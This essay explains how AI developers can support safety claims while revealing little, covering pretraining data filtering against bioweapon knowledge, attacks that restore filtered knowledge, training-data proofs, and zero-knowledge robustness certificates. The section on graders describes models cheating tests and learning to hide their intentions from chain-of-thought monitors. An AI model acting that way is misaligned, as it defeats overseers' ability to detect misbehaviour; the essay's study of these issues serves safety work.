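A developer might argue that its language model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because the developer removed the relevant texts from the pretraining data, the documents from which a model first learns language. No theorem proves that a model trained without this material lacks the ability. A model may work out 17 × 23 even if that product appeared in no document, because it can learn multiplication from other examples. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee this either, since it limits the influence of single records and a subject like virology may fill millions of them. The claim about the corpus is therefore a process premise in an empirical argument, and inferring the model's abilities from it depends on experiments with other models.

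### What filtering does to a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and the second used a small classifier to judge whether the flagged document was about the subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

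The filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge and showed no apparent loss outside biology. They did no better than chance when rating each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text.

Filtering was much better than circuit breaking at keeping the knowledge from being restored. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still resisted, and they withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, though it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of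 biology. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could do far more fine-tuning than the researchers did.

The argument fails when somebody supplies the material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. The experiments therefore support the claim that the filtered models can't recall this material, but not that they can't use it, and a model with web search may be able to find it. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

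Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that scored above a threshold on a classifier. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above guessing. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the test shows only that filtering removed a third of a small amount. They did not determine how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning could restore.

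A newer method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and the effect grew with model size. That trend is encouraging for developers of larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. A much more capable model might be able to deduce the missing information from the remaining data, and experiments at this scale can't rule that out.

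### What the premise gives away

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they measured success.

One reason may be that a list of excluded topics also shows what the developer considers dangerous. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments, explains that the researchers could be relatively open because they filtered only proxy knowledge. A keyword list for truly dangerous material could help the people it is supposed to stop. It would also show anyone trying to slip such material into a future corpus which words to avoid.

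Suppose an outsider considers four topics and thinks the developer is equally likely to have filtered any combination of them, including none. There are 16 combinations, so the full list of filtered topics reveals log2(16) = 4 bits. The statement "We filtered biology" leaves eight combinations, so it reveals only 1 bit, and it is enough for an argument about biological weapons.

The threshold means little without the classifier. Chen and colleagues report a threshold of 0.939, but a developer could square both the threshold and every score, and the new threshold of 0.882 would remove exactly the same documents. Someone who has the classifier can learn much more from the threshold, such as how much ordinary chemistry and biology the developer was willing to lose.

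Figures about the filter can also reveal the size of the corpus. If a developer says that it removed 8.42% of its documents and elsewhere that it removed 34 million, the corpus had about 34/0.0842 = 404 million documents. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, so a reader who could estimate the classifier's computation could multiply it by about 120 to get the amount used in training.

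If the filter is public, the percentage removed can by itself help identify the training data. A reader can run the filter on several known collections of text and see which lose about 8.4%. A corpus with more scientific papers would probably lose more, so the figure is evidence about the mixture of sources. Rounding it to "under 10%" would discard most of that evidence.

Outsiders can partly detect filtering even if the developer doesn't disclose it. If a model does well in most subjects but knows almost nothing about virology, a clinic with query access may suspect an intervention, but it can't easily tell whether the developer filtered the data or suppressed the knowledge afterwards. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune a copy on ordinary text and ask the virology questions again. If the knowledge returns, the developer probably suppressed it after training, as with circuit breaking;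 if it doesn't, filtering is more likely. The auditor would then learn little from the statement "We filtered virology out of the pretraining data", but would still learn something from details about the classifier and the size of the corpus.

### Four ways to word the premise

A developer reveals the most by publishing the whole filter, including its keywords, classifier and threshold. A sceptic can then run it on their own documents and look for dangerous passages it misses. They could also filter a public corpus, train a small model on the result and test what the model knows. But they still can't tell whether the developer used this filter on its own model's training data.

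A developer could instead say that its filter meets a named standard. Such a standard might require a filter to catch at least 95% of a reference set of hazardous documents. Readers would learn which topics the standard covers, but not which classifier or threshold the developer used. A sceptic could read the standard, ask who ran the test and decide whether 95% is enough, given that a filter with that catch rate could leave 50,000 hazardous documents in a corpus that originally had a million.

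A filter's high score on reference documents may also be a poor guide to its effect on a model. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose. The most accurate classifier scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and one that used much less compute scored 0.94. When they added the more accurate classifier as a second stage after the other, the language model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful test than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A standard that measured the knowledge of models trained on filtered data would avoid this problem, but testing a filter would take far more compute.

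A third wording hides the topics and the classifier from the reader. The developer publishes commitments to its corpus, its classifier and the threshold t, then proves in zero knowledge that

for every document d in the committed corpus, score(d) ≤ t

A sceptic can check the proof and knows that the developer can't swap the classifier later. But a classifier that scores every document zero also satisfies the statement. To rule this out, the sceptic could submit hazardous test documents and ask for a proof that each one scores above t. If 100 randomly chosen documents all do, the sceptic can be 95% confident that the classifier catches at least 97% of documents like them, because 0.97^100 is just under 5%. The sceptic also learns something about what the filter covers from each answer, so the developer should limit the number of requests.

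Proving the statement for a whole corpus would take an enormous amount of computing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about 2,880 processor-hours (a day and a half on 80 processors). If proving each calculation took 1,000 times as long as doing it, proving the whole run would take about 2.9 million processor-hours. The developer could instead prove the scores of a random sample, but this works badly for rare material. If 1,000 sampled documents all score below t, the sceptic can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the corpus scores t or higher. In a corpus of 400 million documents, that could be as many as 1.2 million documents.

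The least revealing option is to leave out any mention of the filter and report that the model lacked the ability when tested, as in "The model scores no better than chance on this test, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject." This doesn't follow from any claim about the corpus, so it replaces the premise rather than weakening it. It is also a weight-level premise, so anyone with the weights can repeat the test, and a clinic with query access can at least ask the model the test questions.

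The test must be hard to pass without the knowledge it is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The standard error for random guessing is then √(0.25 × 0.75/868) = 1.5 percentage points, so a model that knows nothing could plausibly score 27%.

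A test showing that a model lacks some knowledge covers only the questions asked and the attacks tried. A claim that the material was filtered out of the pretraining data gives some reason to expect ignorance on other questions too. But for a sceptic who wants to know whether the model knows a particular body of material, the test is more direct evidence than the filter, though it reveals almost nothing about how the developer made the model ignorant.

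### Proving what the training data was

All the wordings that mention a corpus share a weakness: the developer may have trained on something else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this with a "proof of training data", their term for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

One of their tools has the developer commit to the random seed before training, so that a dishonest developer can't search afterwards for a seed that fits a false story. Another uses the fact that a network temporarily overfits to data it was just trained on. If the loss on a document falls from 2.9 in one saved copy of the network to 2.6 in the next, while the loss on similar documents barely changes, the network was probably trained on that document between the two copies. Much of the difference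 may disappear within a few thousand steps, so the verifier needs copies from throughout training.

Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack then known from earlier research on proving that training took place. But it is harder to prove that a document was absent from the training data than that it was present, because the overfitting test needs a specific document to check, and a verifier looking for undisclosed material doesn't have that document.

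The verifier can instead repeat parts of the training. They start from one saved copy, train on the declared data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. If training has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random, a developer who hid extra documents in a single segment has a 5% chance of being caught. If the extra documents were spread over 60 segments, the chance would be about 95%. Small differences between computers make the results vary slightly, so a handful of extra documents might go undetected even in a repeated segment.

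To do this, the verifier must see the training data in order, the code, the settings and the intermediate weights. This is nearly the whole training recipe, so a developer would probably show it only to an auditor it trusted. The developer can still keep its filter secret, because a verifier who has the real corpus can search it for the excluded material with their own filter.

### The EU's summary of training content

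The EU's AI Act already requires a much less detailed statement about training data. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025.

In the template, companies report the types of data, the main sources and the approximate size of the corpus. They have to name large public datasets. For text and images they collected from the web themselves, they list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, though smaller companies can list fewer. They also say whether they used licensed data, data from their users or text generated by other models.

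To protect trade secrets, the Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Companies report the amount of text in wide ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That range would cover both the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and a corpus ten times larger. Companies don't have to list each work they used or publish the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

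Under the template, the developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a filter for hazardous biology seems to fall outside this description. A sceptic who finds a large archive of biology papers among the listed domains can ask what the developer did with them, but the summary doesn't show which papers the filter kept. The summary is more useful to publishers who want to know whether a developer copied their websites.

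### Graders that don't see the model's reasoning

A premise about training history can also concern the feedback a model received. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under one of the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

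In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a grader, another language model that reads a record of each attempt and scores it. If a model writes "I'll make the test pass without fixing the bug" and then does so, a grader that reads this will mark the attempt down. The model can earn a better score by fixing the bug, or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to hide its intentions, a monitor that reads its reasoning will miss the cheating.

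The safety argument's conclusion is roughly that if the model misbehaves, a monitor will probably detect it from the model's reasoning. This requires that training did not teach the model to hide its intentions, that the model needs written reasoning to misbehave in serious ways, and that the monitor is good at detecting misbehavior. The premise about graders supports only the first requirement.

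The premise can be stated exactly. For any task, any result and any two chains of thought,

score(task, reasoning 1, result) = score(task, reasoning 2, result)

A developer can test whether a grader's input includes the reasoning by replacing the reasoning in recorded attempts and running the grader again. If the scores change by more than the grader's usual random variation, the input includes the reasoning. The developer can publish the result without publishing the grader's instructions.

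Even if the equation holds, training may still put some pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of its reasoning too. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that later fine-tuned its model on tidied-up reasoning would satisfy the premise and still weaken the argument.

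OpenAI has already broken this rule by accident. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, presents evidence that made the company less concerned about these particular incidents. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.

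The accident shows that a developer can sincerely state a false premise about the training process. "We aim to keep reasoning away from graders" describes a policy, but the argument depends on what happened during the training run. The accident also suggests that the argument can hold despite small violations. A weaker premise, such as "Graders saw the reasoning in at most 1% of attempts", might be enough, but the incidents don't show how much exposure would be too much.

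Measurement can partly replace this premise, as it can the premise about filtered data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Such a test needs cases where the evaluators know the model misbehaved, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to provoke.

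The premise that graders couldn't see the model's reasoning reveals little about the developer's training methods. It implies that the developer uses reinforcement learning with automated graders on a model that reasons in writing, which outsiders already knew about OpenAI. It reveals nothing about the tasks, the rewards or the grader's instructions. An observer who was already fairly sure the premise was true learns little from the statement. The main drawback for the developer is lower training quality, because a grader that can't read the reasoning will miss some of the cheating that OpenAI wants graders to penalise.

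The evidence for the premise reveals much more about training than the premise itself does, because it includes the training code and records of what the graders received. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors can get access to source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

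## Robustness proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets any outsider check a claim about a developer's weights without seeing them or having to trust an assessor's report. Zhong and colleagues built a system called PANDA that does this for local robustness. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the network, so its premises don't have to include the training method. But the conditions inside a proof can leak facts about the weights, and PANDA's designers had to change one condition to prevent this.

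### Committing to numbers without showing them

The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them.

One common kind, the Pedersen commitment, combines the secret value v with a random number r. A toy version calculates 2^v × 3^r and takes the remainder after division by 23. With v = 3 and r = 4, the product is 8 × 81 = 648, so the commitment is 4. With v = 5 and r = 2, the product is 32 × 9 = 288, so the commitment is 12.

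A verifier who sees only the commitments 4 and 12 can multiply them to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. That is also the commitment to 3 + 5 = 8 with r = 4 + 2 = 6. So if the developer claims that a third commitment, 2, hides the sum of the first two values, the verifier can check this without learning any of the three. Real systems use enormous numbers, because with numbers this small anyone could find another v and r that give the same commitment.

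The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the developer knows hidden values, called the witness, that make the public statement true. An honest developer can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one with realistic computing power almost never can. In PANDA, the witness contains the weights and every intermediate result of the robustness calculation.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

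That calculation is CROWN, a bounding method that many leading verifiers build on. CROWN bounds each neuron's value from below and above with two linear formulas in the inputs, instead of two fixed numbers.

In the toy network from the section on interval bounds, the total is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2). Interval bounds couldn't prove that this stays above 0.7, but CROWN can because it keeps the formulas. The x2 terms cancel, leaving 2x1, which never falls below 0.8.

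ReLU isn't a straight line, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and is 0.75(z + 1). The lower line is either 0 or z. CROWN substitutes such lines for the ReLUs, working backwards through the layers until only the network's input remains, and then calculates the worst case within ε.

PANDA adds the cryptography as follows:

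1. The developer runs CROWN privately. It rounds all values to whole-number multiples of a small unit, because most zero-knowledge proofs can't handle real numbers.
2. It commits to the weights and to all the lines and bounds that CROWN produced.
3. It proves that each committed result follows correctly from earlier ones. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it proves that the input and output appear as a pair in a public table.
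4. It proves that the final upper bound on the wrong class's score minus the right one's is at most zero.

The developer only has to prove that the lines enclose the curve, not how it found them. Leaving the search out of the proof saves a lot of computation.

The verifier still sees the input x0, the radius ε, the claim about the classes, the activation functions and the architecture, including its layer sizes. The verifier also knows that the developer used CROWN. The architecture determines which parts the proof must contain, so the number of parts doesn't depend on the weights.

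### A check that hides which case applies

For ReLU, the developer proves that the upper line meets the curve at both ends of the neuron's range, and that the lower line's slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1. These conditions are the same whether the neuron is always on, always off or able to switch (unstable), so the verifier can't count the unstable neurons. That count would have been evidence of interval training.

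Smooth S-shaped activations such as tanh are harder. An upper line must stay on or above the tanh curve for every z between l and u. The gap between them is smallest at l, at u, or at a point where the line and the curve have the same slope. There are at most two such points, z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, so checking four points is enough.

z1 or z2 may lie outside the range, where the line can safely run below the curve. The natural check therefore has three cases for each point: it lies left of the range, it lies right of the range, or the line is on or above the curve there. The developer would have to declare which case applies, and this would reveal something about l and u, which depend on the secret weights.

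The largest network that Zhong and colleagues tested has 3,072 hidden neurons, each with an upper and a lower line. At two declarations per line, one image would require 12,288 declarations. Someone who collected them for many images might be able to estimate how wide the neurons' ranges are, and those widths could be evidence of how the developer trained the network.

Zhong and colleagues replace the cases with conditions that are the same for every neuron. For the upper line, they are:

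- The line is on or above the curve at l and at u.
- The line is on or above the curve at z1, even if z1 is outside the range.
- (u − z2) × (line at z2 − curve at z2) ≥ 0.

If z2 is less than u, the first factor in the last condition is positive, so the line must be on or above the curve at z2. If z2 is greater than u, the factor is negative, so the line must be on or below the curve there. A valid bound doesn't need to satisfy this second requirement, but Zhong and colleagues prove that CROWN's lines always do.

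Take tanh on the range from −1.5 to 0.2. CROWN joins the ends of the curve with the line 0.649z + 0.068, and z2 is 0.682. At that point the line's height is 0.510 and the curve's is 0.593, so the product is

(0.2 − 0.682) × (0.510 − 0.593) = 0.040

and the line passes. If the range runs from −1.5 to 1.5 instead, CROWN picks a line that touches the curve at z2 = 0.632, so the product is zero and the line passes again. The verifier checks the same inequality both times and can't tell which situation it was.

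The new conditions reject some valid lines. Raising the line in the first example by 0.1 gives a looser upper bound that is still correct. But the line is now 0.017 above the curve at z2, so the product is −0.008 and the check fails. CROWN never uses such a line, so the developer doesn't lose any certificates.

The premise became stricter, yet the verifier learns less because the developer no longer has to declare a case. A bounding method that chooses lines other than CROWN's might lose some certificates under the stricter premise. The theorem about CROWN's lines also assumes exact arithmetic, although in the experiments PANDA could prove every claim that CROWN had certified.

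### What PANDA can prove so far

The table gives average results on one processor core. The first three networks classify MNIST digits and have 2.9 million parameters each. The last one sorts medical queries into high and low risk, much like the hospital's model.

| Network | CROWN alone (seconds) | Making the proof (seconds) | Checking the proof (seconds) | Proof size (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
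| Digits, ReLU | 0.44 | 226 | 9.6 | 17 |
| Digits, sigmoid | 0.47 | 327 | 14.1 | 31 |
| Digits, tanh | 0.46 | 334 | 14.3 | 32 |
| Medical queries, ReLU | 0.00013 | 23 | 0.8 | 3 |

Each proof covers one input. Proving the claim for 10,000 digits with the ReLU network would take about 26 days on one core, and checking the proofs would take more than a day. The developer can spread this work over many cores, but the computing time makes certifying a few important inputs much more attractive than certifying a whole test set.

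Two gaps separate these experiments from a usable certificate, and the first is rounding. PANDA proves that the rounded calculation satisfies its conditions, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this makes even the rounded network robust. For example, a true upper bound of 0.4 of the smallest unit rounds down to zero, so the final condition holds even though the true bound is positive.

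For the networks in the table, the rounded bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3%. They differed by 12.6% for a tiny network that used 8 bits of precision instead of 14. A cautious customer could ask for a proof that the final bound is well below zero, to leave room for error. This would be a practical safeguard rather than a guarantee, and it would reveal slightly more about the network.

The second gap is that the tested code used versions of the cryptographic protocols that aren't zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time only by a small constant factor, but they warn against using the current code to protect confidential weights. The times in the table are therefore for a system that doesn't yet hide the weights reliably.

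### Who learns what in other systems

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies a kind of fairness while hiding the weights from customers. The certificate gives a radius within which a person's non-sensitive details can change without affecting the decision, whatever their gender or other sensitive attribute. The developer finds this radius by fixing the sensitive attribute at each possible value, measuring the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, and reporting the smallest distance.

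As Yadav and colleagues describe it, this calculation never checks that the label is the same for each value of the attribute. Suppose a bank's model approves every man and rejects every woman. The label never changes within either group, so the model would get a perfect certificate. An additional proof that the starting labels match would fix this. Zero-knowledge proofs make such mistakes harder to notice, because outsiders can't inspect the model and have to rely on the encoded conditions.

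A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and crossing from one region into the next switches a neuron on or off. FairProof searches outwards from an input until it reaches a change of label. Its proof reveals the network's architecture and how many boundaries between regions the search processed. Networks trained with interval bounds have fewer neurons that switch near an input, so a low count might be a sign of this kind of training.

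The radius itself could also be evidence of how a model was trained. Yadav and colleagues trained models with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and found consistently larger radii for the models they expected to be fairer. They describe their method as independent of the training pipeline, which is true of the proof, but a reader with many certificates could still guess at the weight decay.

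In FairProof, the developer also proves with each certificate that the customer's answer came from the committed weights. PANDA does not include this proof, so a clinic that relies on a PANDA certificate would need a separate one. But FairProof works only for very small networks. On the smallest digit network that Zhong and colleagues tried, it ran out of time on four images and out of memory on the fifth.

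*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also hides the customer's input. Its system, SecureCROWN, splits every secret number into two random-looking shares, one for the developer and one for the customer. For example, if sums keep only their last two digits, a weight of 3 could be split into 71 and 32, since 71 + 32 = 103. Neither share reveals anything by itself. The parties run CROWN on the shares and combine only the shares of the final result.

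SecureCROWN avoids cases too. CROWN's slope for a ReLU depends on whether the neuron is on, off or able to switch, but one formula covers all three:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l))

A range from −1 to 3 gives 3/4, a range from 1 to 3 gives 1, and a range from −3 to −1 gives 0. The real system adds a tiny constant to the denominator so it can't be zero. Neither party finds out which neurons can switch.

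The architecture is public, and the customer learns the numerical lower bound on the gap between two classes' scores. This is more than the yes or no that a PANDA verifier gets. The developer can't see the radius, so the customer could make it tiny, and the bound would then almost exactly equal the gap. By repeating this, a customer who normally sees only labels could collect detailed outputs that help with guessing training settings or even reconstructing weights. The developer could reduce the leak by revealing only whether the bound is positive and by limiting the number of requests.

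Song and colleagues also assume that both parties follow the protocol honestly, and that a trusted third party supplies random numbers without colluding with either of them. The system works only for fully connected ReLU networks. Its results matched those of ordinary CROWN in every test, and runs took 0.1 to 200 seconds. But the result can convince only the customer who took part, and it shows nothing if the developer cheated. A hospital that wants to convince the public needs something like PANDA.

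Another system, Azkaban, uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify private networks with a different bounding method, DeepZono. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban accounts for rounding in a way that provably keeps the bounds valid, which PANDA doesn't. They report that PANDA generates proofs faster and that its proofs are much smaller, and they suggest that it could adopt Azkaban's treatment of rounding.

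*FairZK* (2025) avoids separate proofs for each input by deriving a fairness bound from the weights and summary statistics of the inputs. It proved this bound for a 47-million-parameter model in 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues note that this kind of global bound is weaker.

*FairZK* also includes a zero-knowledge proof for the spectral norm of a matrix, which a developer needs to prove a Lipschitz bound without revealing the weights. In principle, the developer could prove the bound once, and a clinic that receives full scores could then certify each answer with a single division. A bound small enough to be useful would still be evidence of Lipschitz-based training.

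### Hiding the architecture

An architecture can reveal a good deal about how a network was trained, as MaxMin activations do in Lipschitz-constrained networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest padding the network with dummy weights and layers to hide its exact dimensions. A developer can add neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero, or layers that copy their input. The public statement then gives only a maximum size, such as "at most eight layers of 2,048 neurons".

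The main drawback of adding neurons is longer computing time. In the worst case, the time grows with the cube of the width and the square of the number of layers, so doubling both would multiply it by 32. The growth was slower in the experiments, where widening a two-layer ReLU network from 20 to 1,024 neurons per hidden layer raised proving time from 23 to 42 seconds.

Adding layers can also make the bounds looser. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, and the next layer copies the ReLU's output through a second ReLU. CROWN may again use the range −1 to 3 for the second ReLU's input, although the first ReLU can't produce a negative number. Applying the upper line twice raises the upper bound at z = −1 from 0 to 0.75. Some inputs might then fail the check even though the network's answers haven't changed. Padding also doesn't hide the type of activation.

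Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, hide the architecture itself. They represent a network as a graph of basic matrix operations. The developer proves each operation separately, then makes a second proof that this chain of proofs is correct. Outsiders see only the second proof, which doesn't reveal the graph.

For M operations on n by n matrices, proving time grows in proportion to Mn², while the proof's size and checking time grow only with log(Mn). Doubling the number of operations doubles the developer's proving time but adds only a small fixed amount to the proof. These growth rates don't show how many hours a network of PANDA's size would take.

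Using this approach for robustness would also require the developer to prove that the hidden calculation is a correct CROWN run for the hidden network. If the architecture is hidden, the verifier can't tell which bounding steps the proof should contain, so without this requirement the developer could substitute a calculation that always produces a safe-looking bound.

### Proving a property or proving a training run

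PANDA proves a property of finished weights, as do the proofs that bound how far a fine-tuned model differs from its base. Other systems prove that the developer carried out a particular training run. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) consider an AI company that wants to prove to a government agency that it trained a network correctly on committed data. The agency doesn't see the data or the weights, but the two parties first agree on the network's structure, the optimiser, the learning rates and the number of steps, so the agency knows most of the training recipe before the proof begins.

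The recipe is public because it determines which calculations the developer has to prove. For each step, the developer proves that the network's outputs, the gradients and the new weights are correct. Sun and colleagues split each ReLU's input into its absolute value and a sign, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones:

input = absolute value × (2 × sign − 1), output = absolute value × sign

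For an input of −3, the absolute value is 3 and the sign is 0, which together give the input, −3, and the ReLU's output, 0. The gradient that flows back through the ReLU is also multiplied by the sign. Committing to these values separately lets the developer combine the proofs for many layers and training steps instead of following the order of training.

For an eight-layer network with over 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, proving one training step took less than a second. A pass through 50,000 training images takes 782 steps, so proving 100 passes would take up to 22 hours. This is fast for such a proof, but the network is tiny by current standards.

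*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduces Kaizen, a more flexible system that lets the developer keep training until the network is good enough, without fixing the number of steps in advance. The data and weights stay hidden, but the verifier still knows that the developer used gradient descent.

A proof of training can show that the developer followed a certified training method, so it reveals more about how the network was trained than a direct proof of robustness does. It is weaker evidence of robustness, however, because the resulting network may still fail on a particular image, whereas PANDA tests the network on that image directly.

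Some claims do need a proof of training, such as the one Confidential-DPproof provides for differential privacy. To show the patients' group that a particular scan wasn't in the training data, the hospital would have to prove that it trained the model on a committed dataset and that the dataset doesn't contain the scan. The hospital should therefore choose the type of proof to suit the claim, and not offer a training proof just because it sounds more thorough.

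### The statement and its truth

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond its statement, but the statement itself can indicate how the network was trained. If CROWN verifies the network on many images at a radius where it fails on ordinary networks, a reader can infer certified training as easily as from an unencrypted certificate.

The experiments with PANDA show that successful verification doesn't always reveal this much. CROWN certified 98 images for a three-layer ReLU digit network with ordinary training and 97 for one with adversarial training, so a reader who learned only that verification had succeeded could hardly tell the two networks apart.

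Failures are harder to hide when the customer knows which claims the developer tried to prove. CROWN certified 54 of 100 inputs for the medical-query network and 3 of 100 for a network that detects text written by bots. If the hospital publishes proofs for 54 queries from a known list of 100, readers can identify the other 46. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the queries itself, but then the clinic can't rule out that the hospital chose only easy ones.

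## Ways to weaken a premise, and what each costs

The same piece of logic decides in every case whether a developer can say less about training and keep its proof. Let θ be a network's finished weights and t the details of a training run. H(θ, t) says that θ came from a run with details t that followed the developer's stated method. P(θ) is the property the developer wants to prove, such as a fixed label within ε of an image. A proof that relies on the training method shows, for every θ and t, that

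H(θ, t) ⇒ P(θ)

where ⇒ means "guarantees". The developer can replace H with any statement W for which

H ⇒ W ⇒ P

If H is true, then W is true as well, and W is still enough to prove P.

### From the training story to the bare property

Suppose the toy network with score w1·x1 + w2·x2 has a developer who reset the weights after every training step, so that w1 stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 and w2 between −2.5 and −1.5. Within 0.1 of the input (0.5, 0.2), x1 is at least 0.4 and x2 is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least 2.5 × 0.4 − 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and the label stays A. The developer could publish any of these statements, each of which follows from the one above it:

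- "We reset the weights to these ranges after every step." (H)
- "w1 is between 2.5 and 3.5, and w2 is between −2.5 and −1.5."
- "w1 is at least 2, and w2 is between −2.5 and 0."
- "The label stays A for every input within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.2)." (P)

The statement that gives both exact ranges is the strongest replacement that mentions only the weights. It is equivalent to "some t exists for which H(θ, t) holds", because any weights in those ranges could have come from such a run. This is enough for the proof because H implies P for every t, and P doesn't depend on t.

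The weakest replacement is P itself. It reveals the least, but P is what the developer had to show, and restating P is no evidence for it. For W to be useful, the reader, or someone the reader trusts, must be able to check it. For a large network, a verifier may need far too long to check P directly, and checking that some t exists could mean searching through every possible training run. An interval bound is a good W because checking it takes one pass through the network.

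The strongest replacement for a premise can still reveal a lot about training. The Cayley transform never produces a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, so the strongest replacement for "We used the Cayley transform" is "Each layer is orthogonal and has no eigenvalue of −1." That rules out BRO, whose layers always have that eigenvalue. The weaker premise "No layer has a norm above 1" is also enough for the certificate, and it is true of both methods.

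Because W guarantees P, a reader who learns W can rule out every training method that P rules out. Rewording the premise therefore cannot hide certified training at a radius where ordinary networks fail.

### Claims about the training itself

This replacement fails when the conclusion, Q(θ, t), is about training, for example "The procedure that produced these weights was differentially private." The patients' group wants to know whether the run that actually took place was private. From "some t exists for which H holds", a reader can conclude only that some private procedure could have produced the file. That is true of every file, since a program that ignores its data could have returned it.

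The developer can still say less about t, for instance by giving a rounded total privacy loss instead of the settings that determine it, but can't leave t out. Filtered pretraining data remains an exception, because a test result replaces that premise rather than weakening it.

### Replace the history with a property of the weights

One way to weaken a premise is to replace a named layer type with a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. The bound is usually easier to refute than the original premise, because anyone with the weights can check it.

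The main drawback is that the property covers only one file, so the hospital has to repeat the check after every monthly retraining. The check also requires either access to the weights or a cryptographic proof, which the developer has to pay for.

The strongest replacements may change little, because a property such as "all singular values equal 1" points to the training method almost as clearly as naming it. The developer can reveal less by choosing a premise closer to P, such as a single bound for the whole network, until the only evidence left is in P itself.

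### Loosen a number

A developer can loosen a number in a premise without losing the guarantee the customer needs, as long as the proof has slack. Suppose the winning class leads by 0.5 and the customer needs a radius of 0.2. The certificate then works for any L below 0.5/(√2 × 0.2) = 1.77, so a developer whose network has L = 1 can state "L is at most 1.7" and still certify that radius.

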